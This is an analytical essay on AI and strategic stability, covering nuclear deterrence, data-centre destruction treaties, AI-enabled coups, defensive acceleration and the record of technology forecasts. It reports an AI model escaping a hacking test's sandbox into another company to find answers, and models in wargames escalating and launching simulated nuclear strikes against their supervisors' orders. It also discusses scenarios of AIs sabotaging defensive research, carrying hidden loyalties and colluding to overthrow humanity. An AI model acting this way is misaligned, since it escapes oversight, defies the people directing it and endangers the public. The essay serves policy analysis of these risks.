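A state that adopts new weapons slowly could still overwhelm its rival by being much richer. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander imagines that the American economy grows by 150 percent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 percent. The first multiplies by 2.5 each year and the second by 2, so America's size relative to China's rises by a factor of 2.5 ÷ 2 = 1.25 a year. After ten years the factor is

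*1.25¹⁰ ≈ 9.3*

At more familiar rates, such gaps have little effect over a decade, in which an economy growing by 3 percent a year gains only about 10 percent on one growing by 2 percent. Alexander's growth rates could hardly last ten years, since the faster economy would end up about 9,500 times its original size. But if they lasted three years, America's economy would roughly double in size relative to China's.

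AI 2040's limit of one doubling a year would prevent this kind of gap if both countries grew at the limit. The governments also confine AI-assisted growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor, partly so that nobody can secretly turn a new factory or medical discovery into a weapon.

Judging by history, a country with nuclear weapons could deter a rival nine times larger, which Alexander writes could easily crush it. The American economy is already more than ten times the size of Russia's at market exchange rates, and fear of nuclear war still keeps the United States from fighting Russia directly. Economic growth would give a state a decisive advantage only if the state could use it to overcome nuclear deterrence.

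### Could a lead undo nuclear deterrence?

Nuclear deterrence works as long as each side could still retaliate after a surprise attack. To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy most of the other side's weapons on the ground and at sea, shoot down the missiles that survived, or prevent anyone from ordering their launch. AI might help with all three.

Missile submarines are the hardest targets, and three NATO countries and Russia rely on them. Pruet and colleagues describe finding them by detecting the slight disturbance that a submarine's metal hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field. Superconductors can detect very small disturbances, but they have to be extremely cold. AI is beginning to show promise in the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, though nobody has confirmed a breakthrough. Such superconductors would make it easier to put detectors all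 over the ocean.

Even good detectors might not let an attacker find every missile submarine at once. Suppose that eight American missile submarines are at sea, and that a rival has an independent 90 percent chance of knowing where each one is. Its chance of finding all eight at the same moment is 0.9⁸, or 43 percent. A single missed submarine could carry about 90 warheads. At 99 percent each, the chance of finding all eight is 92 percent, which still leaves about a one in thirteen chance of catastrophe.

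Missile defence has a similar problem with small failures. Outside the atmosphere, a light decoy follows the same path as a heavy warhead, so the defender has to tell them apart or shoot at everything. But defences would have fewer missiles to stop after a successful first strike. The number of warheads that get through is

*warheads × share that survives the strike × share that passes the defences*

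The table applies this to the 1,550 deployed strategic warheads New START allowed Russia, and to the roughly 600 warheads the Pentagon estimated China had in 2024. It assumes that the victim launches every warhead that survives.

| First strike destroys | Defences stop | Land, out of 1,550 | Land, out of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | None | 155 | 60 |
| 90% | 90% | 16 | 6 |
| 99% | 90% | 1.6 | 0.6 |
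| 99% | 99% | 0.2 | 0.06 |

In the last row, the attacker would probably escape retaliation. This is why people worry more about new sensors and new defences together than about either alone, and why a smaller arsenal is easier to threaten. But these figures are averages, and an attacker can't test the whole system before relying on it. If there were a 5 percent chance that the other side had learned to fool both the sensors and the defences, the attacker would face the same chance of nearly full retaliation.

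Scholars of deterrence emphasize this uncertainty. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that a government would struggle to gain enough confidence to attack, even with very capable AI. Edward Geist of RAND notes that AI can aid deception as well as detection, for example by helping a navy make decoys that sound like submarines. Others are less reassured. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers by experts who disagree on whether AI as capable as people would transform the nuclear balance or mainly give destructive power to more groups.

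An economy nine times larger would weaken part of the sceptics' case. A rival can usually defeat missile defences by building more warheads, and Russia has faced no treaty limit on doing so since New START expired in February 2026. But if one side had robots to build interceptors by the million, the other might not be able to keep up.

The purpose of attacking command systems would be to stop the order to retaliate. In an incident that Kokotajlo discussed with 80,000 Hours in July 2026, an OpenAI model taking a hacking test broke out of its test environment and into another company, Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers. Nuclear command networks are much better protected, and states have planned for losing them. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, for the captain to open if Britain no longer exists. Cutting communications therefore might not prevent retaliation,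 and an unexplained failure during a crisis could convince a government that an attack had begun.

Using AI in these systems brings its own dangers. Commanders want nuclear weapons to work whenever the proper authority orders their use, and never otherwise. Automation that makes an ordered launch more certain may also make a mistaken one more likely. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which five language models played national leaders. All of them showed some tendency to escalate, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation. In a 2025 study of twelve newer models, better reasoning did not remove the problem, and some models launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. AI has improved greatly since then, and choices in a game have no real consequences, but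 the results are a good reason to keep such models away from the launch decision.

AI looks unlikely to give any state a safe first strike within a decade of slow takeoff, unless superintelligence or a very large industrial lead comes first. But a government might start a war because it wrongly believed that its deterrent was about to fail. Kokotajlo imagines Vladimir Putin worrying that American AI will find a counter to his nuclear arsenal "any month now".

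### When would the weaker side strike first?

Pruet and colleagues compare two cases. If military benefits grow gradually with investment in AI, a state that is behind has little reason to attack, because it could tolerate the result of waiting. If a small lead can suddenly become decisive, attacking before that happens may seem less bad than waiting. Suppose a government counts a war over data centres as a loss of 30 and domination by its rival as a loss of 100. It would prefer war once it thought the chance of domination if it waited was above 30 percent.

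In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed building a form of deterrence on this fear. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of nuclear war. If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might corrupt a training run, attack a data centre's power supply with malware or, as a last resort, bomb the site. Expecting this, each state would be reluctant to make such a bid. The three believe states are already close to this situation. To make it safer, they want governments to announce in advance how they would escalate, let rivals see more of what data centres are doing, and build data centres far from cities.

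If the threat worked, it would also slow the takeoff. No country could develop superintelligence alone, so the powers would have to agree on terms, at least tacitly, and researchers would gain time to make AI safe.

Critics doubt that governments could tell when to act. A missile launch is easy to recognise, but the step from useful AI to a bid for dominance may look like one more training run. A slow takeoff makes this harder. If a slightly better model appears every few months, no single model seems worth a war, and the leader may reach a decisive advantage without crossing an obvious threshold.

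Sabotage might also delay a project only briefly. A company could keep copies of its model elsewhere, spread its work over many sites or move it underground. Bombing data centres on a nuclear power's territory could start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent, so the leading state might not believe the threat. MAIM may discourage the most reckless projects, but it is not a reliable way to secure a ten-year delay.

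### Data centres as hostages

AI 2040 tries to make the threat more credible by writing it into the treaty. Under mutually assured compute destruction, each side can destroy the AI computing power that the other has built since the deal began. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the new chips might stop working unless they regularly received a code from the rival country. The United States might also build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China might build its own in Canada, close enough for the rival to seize them. The staff would presumably wreck the chips before the rival could take them. Kokotajlo suggests using both methods, since politicians may distrust a switch that somebody could hack.

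This would be much less bloody than firing missiles at data centres in northern Virginia. It would also undo the growth in computing power that makes a broken deal so dangerous. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Davidson calculates that the world's AI computing power would be about 100 times its 2030 level by 2033 and 10,000 times by 2040. He assumes each tenfold increase makes a takeoff about five times faster. If the deal collapsed and nobody destroyed the new chips, a takeoff that would have lasted a year with 2030's computing power would last about two weeks in 2033 (365 ÷ 5²) and about 14 hours in 2040 (365 ÷ 5⁴).

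At those speeds, even a few days' delay in detecting a violation could make the scheme fail. In that time, a cheating state could send copies of its models elsewhere, secretly disable the switches in its chips, or fly in troops to defend its data centres. Davidson also thinks the scheme would work less well with more than two powers. If Europe caught up and put some of its data centres within China's reach, the United States would have to rely on China to destroy them.

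Davidson worries most that a government might be able to punish a violation but choose not to. The fear of retaliation that deters states from nuclear attack could also deter them from enforcing the treaty. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres, but it would then lose its own. It would also have to destroy the chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them, and by the late 2030s that might mean destroying most of the physical economy on both sides.

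The punishment might also leave China further behind. Davidson notes that in 2040 the United States has 35 percent of the world's AI computing power and China has 20 percent. Both also keep older chips in storage, which the scheme does not threaten. If only the stored chips survived, the American share would be 80 percent and the Chinese share 8 percent.

A critic who debated the plan with the AI Futures Project worried instead that China might be too eager to trigger the destruction. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China could gain by triggering it even if nobody had cheated. Whether China would be too eager or too reluctant depends on what it counts as winning, and American negotiators couldn't be sure which to expect.

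The same critic objected that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes. In AI 2040, a Chinese company discovers in 2031 how to make AI learn on the job. American regulators consider this dangerous, but Chinese regulators do not. The two presidents argue, bargain and threaten until they agree on a ban. The critic asked whether the plan was to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". One of the scenario's writers replied that they had debated how much structure to add and would welcome a better design, but that transparency and mutual vulnerability were already an improvement on the present.

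Kokotajlo accepts that destroying data centres would be hugely expensive and says that it should be, because otherwise governments would do it over tariffs. He argues that the high cost will lead them to do it only to stop something that terrifies them, and to settle lesser disputes by ordinary diplomacy. He concedes that they may hesitate over a project that is probably safe and may misjudge the danger, but says they would at least have had several years to study it.

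Much therefore depends on how clear the danger looks. If everyone could see that a state was about to build an uncontrollable superintelligence, its rivals would probably act. If experts disagreed, as they usually do, the cheating state would gain time while they debated. As a possible fix, Forethought mentions letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. This would avoid the delay, but no human could catch a false alarm, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983 when he correctly decided that a computer warning of five American missiles was a mistake. The AI systems would also have no past violations to learn from.

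Davidson's preferred alternative is to stop the growth in chips and let algorithms improve slowly. Governments could later allow more chips if that proved safer, but would find it very hard to scrap thousands of valuable data centres. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable variant, but he prefers the original because nobody can uninvent an algorithm and because the safest designs may need ten times as much computing power. If mutual assured destruction is as fragile as Davidson fears, it is safer to start with his plan.

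### Ban superweapons, or race to build them?

A deal on chips would not settle what the permitted AIs may design. The genius-level AIs of the mid-2030s could work on weapons as well as medicine, and Larsen's *Plan A* research list says the team has not decided whether the United States and China should allow weapons work. A ban on AI superweapons might give a state that develops them in secret a military advantage over one that obeys, but without a ban, the two countries may start an arms race that could destroy the planet.

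Arms treaties are easier to enforce when the weapons are easy to detect, as two treaties from 1972 show. The Biological Weapons Convention, which more than a hundred countries eventually joined, had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences, which need large radars that satellites can see, and it lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. A ban on AI superweapons would likewise be easier to enforce on interceptors in orbit or a fleet of submarine hunters than on a virus or malware.

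Inspectors have found ways to check physical weapons. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so experts built a device that told them apart by the neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nobody can measure an AI system's dangerous abilities in a comparable way. AI also changes faster than diplomats negotiate, and private companies lead its development. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) likewise found in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that several features of AI make its military use hard to control, though they thought some early steps would improve the odds of later agreements.

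Cheating is a more serious problem for a ban on weapons than for the limits on chips. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China favours arms control for AI because it intends to cheat and gain an advantage. Plan A's limits on chips can work despite some cheating, because a covert AI project would progress slowly. A weapons laboratory might need far fewer chips, especially if it could ask the permitted AIs innocent-looking questions.

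The two governments would also have to agree on what balance of power to preserve. Friedman observes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A attracts China by letting it catch up, which is what Washington would find hardest to accept. A deal that preserved America's lead would look to Beijing like containment. A ban on new weapons would raise the same problem, because it favours whoever is ahead when it begins. In June, Ferguson (2026) saw little sign of an American-Chinese agreement on AI arms.

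Another option is to put most of the effort into defence. Larsen wants somebody to work out how the governments in AI 2040 should spend $100 trillion in the mid-2030s on protection against engineered diseases, cyberattacks, manipulation and other threats. Vaccines and secure software make everyone safer, including rivals, so governments could share them freely. But a state whose missile defences could block retaliation would be freer to attack. The sensible compromise is probably to ban the few visible systems that threaten nuclear deterrence, such as large missile defences and networks for tracking submarines, and to share defences against weapons that inspectors can't see.

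### Soldiers who cannot refuse

New weapons could also change who holds power inside a country, because robot soldiers would obey whoever controlled their software. Someone who wants to seize power illegally has always needed other people to carry out the orders, and those people could refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

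*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could help a small group take over. A head of state could commission military AI systems that are openly loyal to that office. Somebody at an AI company could secretly train models to serve one person, and the armed forces might then install those models without knowing this. Or a few people could have sole use of AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking and designing weapons.

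Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that once superintelligences command a robot army, the police and the regular armed forces no longer hold the real power. In a slow takeoff, the danger of a coup could come earlier, because human-level AI would be enough to operate robot soldiers. AI 2040 describes several years in which robots do most physical work and people still give the orders. Loyalty tests for the remaining human officers would make a coup even easier.

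In *Introducing Plan A*, governments hand control of things like nuclear missiles to AIs around 2040, once people are sure the AIs are trustworthy. An AI would then refuse a president who tried to use the missiles in a coup. This would protect people only if the AI's values were public and nobody had planted a hidden loyalty in it, and it would not protect them in the years just before the handover.

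Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that military AI should obey the law instead of any individual, that independent experts should check models for secret loyalties, and that no single official should control the whole system. A legislature could buy robots from several companies and put them under separate commands, so that a plotter would have to win over or hack them all. Generals may object that robots that question orders will lose to robots that don't, and a government that keeps human soldiers as a safeguard may fear a rival that has replaced its soldiers with robots. A treaty that limited robot armies on both sides would make it easier for each country to keep human soldiers, who can refuse orders.

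## Does the order in which the technologies arrive matter?

Robot armies would be less dangerous in a country that had already settled who may command them. How much good or harm other inventions do also depends on what people have built or agreed on beforehand.

In a 2002 paper on the risk of human extinction, Bostrom turned this idea into a policy, which he called differential technological development. He proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. With nanotechnology, for example, he wanted defences in place before many states could build the weapons. In *Superintelligence* he conjectured that if research never stops, people will eventually gain every important ability that technology can provide. The order would then matter more, because refusing to invent a weapon would only postpone it,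 while a defence that came ten years earlier could save many lives in the meantime.

The policy is easy to apply to vaccines but hard to apply to lie detectors, because they could help either treaty inspectors or a dictator. The effect of such inventions depends on who has them as well as when they arrive.

### From Bostrom to d/acc

The Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin took up the idea in his essay "My techno-optimism". According to Fortune (2023), he was responding to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wanted faster progress in nearly every kind of technology. Buterin wanted to speed up defensive technology in particular. He called this d/acc, for defensive acceleration, though the "d" can also stand for "decentralised" or "democratic". Nielsen (2023) observes in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* that d/acc is not simply a call to stop, slow down or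 go faster.

Buterin's main addition is decentralisation. Bostrom's principle would allow a single powerful authority to run everyone's defences, whereas Buterin wants defences that towns, companies and individuals can run themselves. Bitcoinist quotes his list of ways an AI might take over: hacking computers, creating a "super-plague", or making people distrust each other. He wants a defence against each.

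### Do everyone else's defences stand still?

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin applied this thinking to the scenario's worse ending. He accepted, for the sake of argument, that AI becomes as powerful as the scenario says, but asked why only the leading AI benefits. The scenario's world has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, yet in mid-2030 the AI quietly infects almost everyone with a dozen bioweapons and triggers them with a chemical spray, killing most people within hours. Buterin argued that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by then, the second-strongest should be able to put filters, lamps and sensors in buildings.

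He estimated that cleaner air would cut the spread of airborne disease fourfold, that telling people at once when they are infected would cut it threefold, and that a modest boost to the immune system would cut it by a factor of 1.5:

*4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18*

Buterin put the total cut at perhaps 10- to 20-fold and thought this would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. That is a little optimistic, because a person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others if nobody is immune. An 18-fold cut would barely be enough, and a tenfold cut would not. If adoption were incomplete and half of all infections happened in places without clean air, the fourfold cut would shrink to 1.6-fold and the total to about sevenfold. But Buterin's argument does not require a perfect defence, because an AI that already held a strong position might not attack if the attack had a good chance of partly failing.

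Buterin made similar arguments about hacking and persuasion. If only an attacker has a superhuman bug-finder, they will find many bugs, but if developers have one too, they can fix the bugs before releasing the software. People could protect themselves from manipulation with a personal AI that runs on their own device and is loyal to them. He admitted that none of this would work if the leading AI already controlled the police, could hack every country's defences at once, or had persuaded people not to defend themselves.

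Kokotajlo replied in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025). He saw no contradiction, because he imagined the leading companies and their AIs buying up, joining or crushing their competitors during 2028. The cures still arrive, but AIs with hostile aims develop nearly all of them and sabotage whatever would block their plans. Nobody in that ending learns to make an AI loyal to anyone, so nobody can build Buterin's personal guardian in time. Kokotajlo feared that even a friendly AI would lose if it were six months behind. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expected that making an AI trustworthy would delay a company by more than three months.

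How much a six-month lead is worth depends on how AI grows. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that if all AIs grow exponentially, the ratios between them stay the same, but if growth itself accelerates, a small lead widens. If capability doubles every year, an AI that is six months ahead is always 1.4 times as capable as its rival. Suppose instead that capability is proportional to 1/*t*, where *t* is the time left until the leader's growth becomes explosive. The leader's advantage is then

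*(t + 6 months) ÷ t*

which is 1.1 when five years remain, 1.5 when one year remains, and 7 when one month remains. Defenders who are slightly behind would therefore have much better prospects in a slow takeoff.

In the discussion of Kokotajlo's reply, Davidson doubted that an AI could sabotage defensive research unnoticed. Employees could ask it for the 50 most promising projects, ask human experts for their own list, and become suspicious if the AI had missed a great idea. Kokotajlo answered that outside experts could easily list reforms that would stop OpenAI from gathering too much power, and that OpenAI is probably not making the best ones, but that this has not convinced the public that the company is evil. He argued that an AI might likewise fund showy defensive projects and neglect the few that mattered. Yudkowsky pointed out that defences often come late even without sabotage. For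 example, when some chatbot users developed delusions, nobody had already built an AI to talk them out of it.

Having several competing AIs would not necessarily help either. Lukas Finnveden thought that if they all had hostile aims, they might cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Davidson asked why one of them would not betray the others to humans for a reward. Finnveden favoured offering such deals but doubted that people would credibly offer enough.

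Buterin was right that AI 2027 leaves something out, since Kokotajlo's explanation relies on mergers that he could not recall the scenario mentioning. But Kokotajlo showed that a consistent story was possible. Scenario writers don't have to let everyone advance at the same rate, but if they give one side an invention, they should say who else could have it and why they don't. They should also apply the same delays to both sides. If shortages and building work hold up air filters for three years, they should hold up the AI's factories too, unless the AI has a way round them. Davidson thought that a defender could tolerate being six months behind if both defences and an AI takeover need years of construction.

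Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version of the story, up to about 2035, in which AIs that the government trusts try to take over and fail. He expected Buterin to have trouble saying who builds the defences and when. That is a fair test, and AI 2040 does not fully pass it. Kokotajlo's explanation does not apply in that scenario, because many companies in several countries reach the same level of AI and then have years to build defences. According to Zvi, the scenario's governments spend a small fraction of their new wealth on defensive acceleration, though Larsen still wants somebody to write the spending plan.

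### Too many chips, too soon

Davidson's "dry tinder" criticism is also about order. He argues that the chips piling up under Plan A would make a takeoff far faster if the deal failed. His estimate of 14 hours for a takeoff in 2040 is probably too short, because more chips would not shorten an experiment that takes a week. But even a takeoff of a month would leave governments little time to respond.

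Algorithms are part of the problem, as well as chips. In his post for Forethought, Davidson points out that governments in Plan A ban the published algorithms they consider too dangerous. A state that broke the deal could start using all the banned algorithms at once. Each year, more companies and countries would also have enough chips to try for superintelligence, and each might be tempted to go first for fear that another would.

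How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without the plan. Davidson notes that if a race is already 99 percent likely to kill everyone, a faster race can't make things much worse. But if the risk is 10 percent because a shortage of chips would prevent an explosion, building more chips could create the danger. Suppose the risk is 5 percent if Plan A holds. Someone who puts the risk at 70 percent without the plan and 90 percent if the plan fails should prefer the plan as long as its chance of failing is below 76 percent. If they put those risks at 10 and 50 percent instead, its chance of failing would have to be below 11 percent.

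The authors knew about the problem before they published, because Davidson had commented on a draft, and *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* counts his criticism among the constructive ones. Their main answer is that countries could threaten to destroy each other's data centres. One of them also told a reader of the *Plan A* research list that it is better to let the number of chips grow than to let algorithms improve, because a covert project can copy an algorithm but not a data centre. Davidson accepts that plentiful computing power has another advantage, which is that companies could make AI more capable by building larger models that reason in ordinary language, instead of more efficient ones that reason in numbers nobody can read.

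One participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion of the scenario supported Davidson's preferred alternative, limiting chips instead of algorithms. This participant called it "Plan A*" and thought that in many possible futures it would gain 15 to 30 years by itself. Another participant doubted that regulating algorithms could slow progress more than twofold, but trusted governments to control chips and factories because they are physical objects. As an example, this participant imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a method that makes its AI more pleasant to use and also slightly smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined for environmental reasons, and by the time it has talked to its Indian counterpart, European and American companies have copied the method.

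Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports that many past improvements in training language models helped more when developers used more computing power. An algorithm that seems harmless in 2030 might therefore be dangerous once companies have a hundred times as many chips. The note calls this moderate evidence that limiting algorithms without limiting chips would fail. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model in which investment in computing power also improves algorithms, so limiting chips would slow both. But the model rules out an explosion driven by software alone, which Plan A is meant to prevent, so it can't show that limiting chips would be enough.

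A reader of Forethought's post raised the main risk, which is that even a small stock of chips might be too many if somebody invented an AI that learned from far fewer examples. Neither version is safe against every discovery. Because chips are so hard to give up once they exist, it would be sensible to keep the stock small until inspectors have shown that they can detect a violation and shut down a data centre within hours.

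### Two orders for robots and lie detectors

The same question applies to robots, which are also hard to give up once an economy depends on them. The table shows two possible orders, as illustrations rather than forecasts. Both assume that mass production starts with a million capable robots and that their number then doubles every year.

| Year | Monitoring and lie detection first | Robots first |
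|---|---|---|
| 2031 | Inspectors can monitor declared data centres | 1 million robots |
| 2033 | Both governments build lie detectors from a published design | 4 million robots, and armies begin to replace soldiers |
| 2034 | 1 million robots | 8 million robots |
| 2036 | 4 million robots | 32 million robots, and one government secretly has a lie detector |
| 2038 | 16 million robots | 128 million robots |

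If lie detectors arrive before robots, American and Chinese examiners start questioning officials while a secret data centre still needs human builders, guards and electricians. With so many people knowing about it, even a weak detector would very probably catch one of them. Soldiers and police are still human too, so a legislature can limit loyalty tests with some hope that the leader will obey. When robots arrive, inspectors can ask the engineers who write the robots' software whether they have built secret loyalties into it.

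A participant in the AI Futures Project thread argued that in Plan A, a secretly built superior AI could take control of a few percent of the existing chips and then of the robots and drones already in use. If there were few robots to seize, the AI would have to build its own, and other countries would probably notice.

In the second order, robots build and guard the secret data centre, and perhaps only two people know about it. The inspectors have no lie detector, and a weak one with a 30 percent chance of catching each person would have only a 51 percent chance of catching at least one. The government does have a detector and can use it to find officials who might talk to inspectors, so the technology protects a covert project that it would otherwise have exposed. The leader can also test the remaining human officers and replace any who fail with robots. The rival government can't check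 what it hears, so it builds more robot soldiers or considers attacking before it falls too far behind.

Some links in these stories have much better support than others.

| Link | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Inspectors can monitor declared data centres | Designs and early tests |
| Someone invents a reliable human lie detector | Conjecture |
| More witnesses make a secret harder to keep | Arithmetic, if the detector's errors are independent |
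| Robots double in number every year | Calculations that assume full automation |
| Human forces sometimes refuse to support a coup | History, including Moscow in 1991 |
| Leaders use lie detectors to test loyalty | Reports about polygraphs at the FBI |
| A leader obeys limits set before robots arrive | Conjecture, though courts and legislatures have restrained leaders before |
| One government keeps a working detector to itself for years | Conjecture |

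Monitoring is less mature than its place at the start of the first order suggests. Inspectors may want to wipe whole racks of machines so that a company can't hide forbidden work in their memory. In an initial test by the engineering firm Amodo Design, this took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes unwiped. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that keeping long-term storage outside the racks might cut the time to 43 minutes. More money would probably help, since this is an ordinary engineering problem.

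Lie detection is much more doubtful. In 2008, the JASON group of scientists told the Pentagon that technology was far from being able to detect malicious intent from a distance, according to Aftergood (2021). Questioning a cooperative official in a quiet room is easier, but nobody has a reliable method for that either.

AI 2040 falls between the two orders. Monitoring comes first and the lie detectors are not one government's secret, but the lie detectors arrive only in about 2037, when robots already do most physical work and there are fewer human witnesses to question. Robots are also likely to come first in reality, since factories already make them. Lie detectors may never be invented, so governments that waited for them before allowing mass production of robots might wait forever. Governments could more easily require working monitors and decide who commands robot forces before the robots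 arrive, because neither step depends on such an uncertain invention.

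## How accurate have forecasts of these technologies been?

Planning the order in which technologies arrive requires guessing when each will come, and experts have published such forecasts for more than sixty years. Their forecasts were most accurate for computers and communications and less accurate for most other technologies, including weapons and medicine. They were also often badly wrong about AI.

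### What experts expected in 1964

*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes a RAND Corporation survey in which 82 experts answered four rounds of questionnaires, about two months apart, on science, population, automation, space, war and weapons. Between rounds, Gordon and Helmer told the experts how the others had answered and asked dissenters for their reasons. This procedure is called the Delphi method. The experts estimated the year by which each invention would have a 50 percent chance of existing.

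| Invention | Median date | Middle half of answers | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots for housework, refuse collection and sewer inspection, in wide use | Between 1979 and 1990 | | Robot vacuum cleaners are common, but people still do most housework |
| Controlled fusion power | 1986 | 1980–2000 | No power station runs on fusion |
| A machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | 1984–2000 | No machine could do this before the 2020s |
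| General immunisation against bacteria and viruses | 1994 | 1983–2000 | Vaccines still target particular diseases |
| Correcting some hereditary defects by changing genes | 2000 | 1990–2010 | Doctors reported the first clear successes in about 2000 |
| Drugs that raise intelligence | Between 2000 and 2020 | | No drug does this |
| A link between brain and computer that extends intelligence | 2010 or 2020, depending on the panel | 1985–2600 or 1990–never | Implants can move a cursor but have not made anyone more intelligent |

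The experts were almost exactly right about when gene therapy would arrive, although a minority had argued that it would come later or never because doctors would have to intervene before birth. They predicted robots much too early. Gordon and Helmer seem to have doubted the robot forecast themselves, since their summary mentions household robots only in its sketch of the year 2100.

The weapons panel was also too optimistic. It expected ground-launched missiles to be quite effective against intercontinental missiles by 1984, with directed-energy beams and air-launched interceptors to follow by 2000. Even today, no country could stop a large nuclear attack.

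The experts' forecasts moved closer together from one round to the next, but they did not always become more accurate. In the third round, the median date for the machine with the high IQ was 1995, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1985 to 2025. Gordon and Helmer then clarified the question, and in the final round the median moved to 1990, which was further from the truth, and the range narrowed to 1984–2000.

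Bauman's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020) reviewed the survey for RAND and found that many of its predictions had come true, including artificial organs and automatic translation. This grading is generous because it gives credit for inventions that arrived decades late, such as translating machines, which the experts had expected by 1984. Some predictions are also too vague to grade. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* gives the example of a 1964 forecast of a central data storage facility, which might or might not describe the internet.

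### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had worked at RAND, and Anthony Wiener published a more ambitious list in their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, naming 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel grade all 100.

*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that eight experts independently rated forecasts by Kahn and Wiener on a five-point scale. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 a good one that had come true, and a 3 something that might still happen. A 4 meant the prediction was wrong, and a 5 meant that the judge wondered what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. About 45 percent of the forecasts counted as accurate, meaning that their average rating was 2 or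 lower.

That standard is slightly harsh. If seven judges gave a forecast a 2 and one gave it a 3, the average was 2.125 and it failed. But the futurist Andy Hines went through the list himself and got a similar result, finding that 49 percent of the innovations had clearly occurred by 2000 and another 25 percent were close.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser admits that the passage is ambiguous, but he takes it to mean that they expected about that share to come true, which would make them hugely overconfident.

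Albright sorted the innovations into nine fields and found that about 80 percent of the forecasts in computing and communications were right. In every other field, including defence, health and biotechnology, the figure was 50 percent or less. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and computers throughout business. The worst-rated included human hibernation, excavation with nuclear explosives, and cheap, reasonably effective ground-based missile defence.

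Albright thinks computing was easier to predict because its trends were already visible in 1967. Computers were steadily becoming cheaper and more capable, which lowered the cost of further innovation and let more people take part in it. This would also explain why RAND's experts were so wrong about machine intelligence. They could see that computers were getting faster, but they had no similar trend for estimating how soon a computer would understand a question in English.

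### Do robots belong with computers?

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) found that forecasts of computers and of autonomous or robotic technologies were more accurate than forecasts of other technologies. The data did not explain why. The study also found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

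*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that in the same study, 38 to 39 percent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14 percent of longer-range forecasts. A forecast succeeded if its timing was off by no more than 30 percent of the predicted interval. By that rule, a forecast made in 2026 that lie detectors will work in 2037, as they do in AI 2040, would succeed if working lie detectors arrived between about 2034 and 2040.

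Kott and Perconti, who worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, found that forecasts about weapons were more accurate. They collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about land warfare in 2020 and had ten senior Army scientists grade them. The forecasts were quite accurate overall, though accuracy differed greatly between information technologies and those with physical effects. Nine scientists graded the forecast that armies would have robotic ground scouts, and seven called it entirely true. Six of the eight who graded the forecast of unmanned tanks or guns said the same.

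Forecasts about these robots did well partly because the test was easy. A forecast counted as entirely true if any developed country had tested a complete system, offered one for sale or used one experimentally. For example, a successful demonstration would be enough for the forecast that swarms of armed drones would be able to destroy many ground targets. But five years after the forecast date, the drones over Ukraine still hardly worked together.

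Forecasts score much lower when judged by sales. *Technology Review*, a magazine published at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, regularly picks technologies that it expects to be breakthroughs. According to *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, only four of 40 picks had passed $10 billion in sales after 10 to 15 years. Some of the others may be useful despite low sales, or may need more time.

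Driverless cars show that a forecast can be right about when a technology will exist but wrong about how widely it will be used. In April 2019, Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. In October 2020, Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened a service with no one at the wheel to the public in part of Phoenix. Tesla did not start selling rides until June 2025, with a few cars in Austin, Texas, each with an employee inside to watch over it. A prediction only that driverless taxis would exist by the end of 2020 would have been right, but Musk's number was hundreds of times too high or more, even counting every company's cars.

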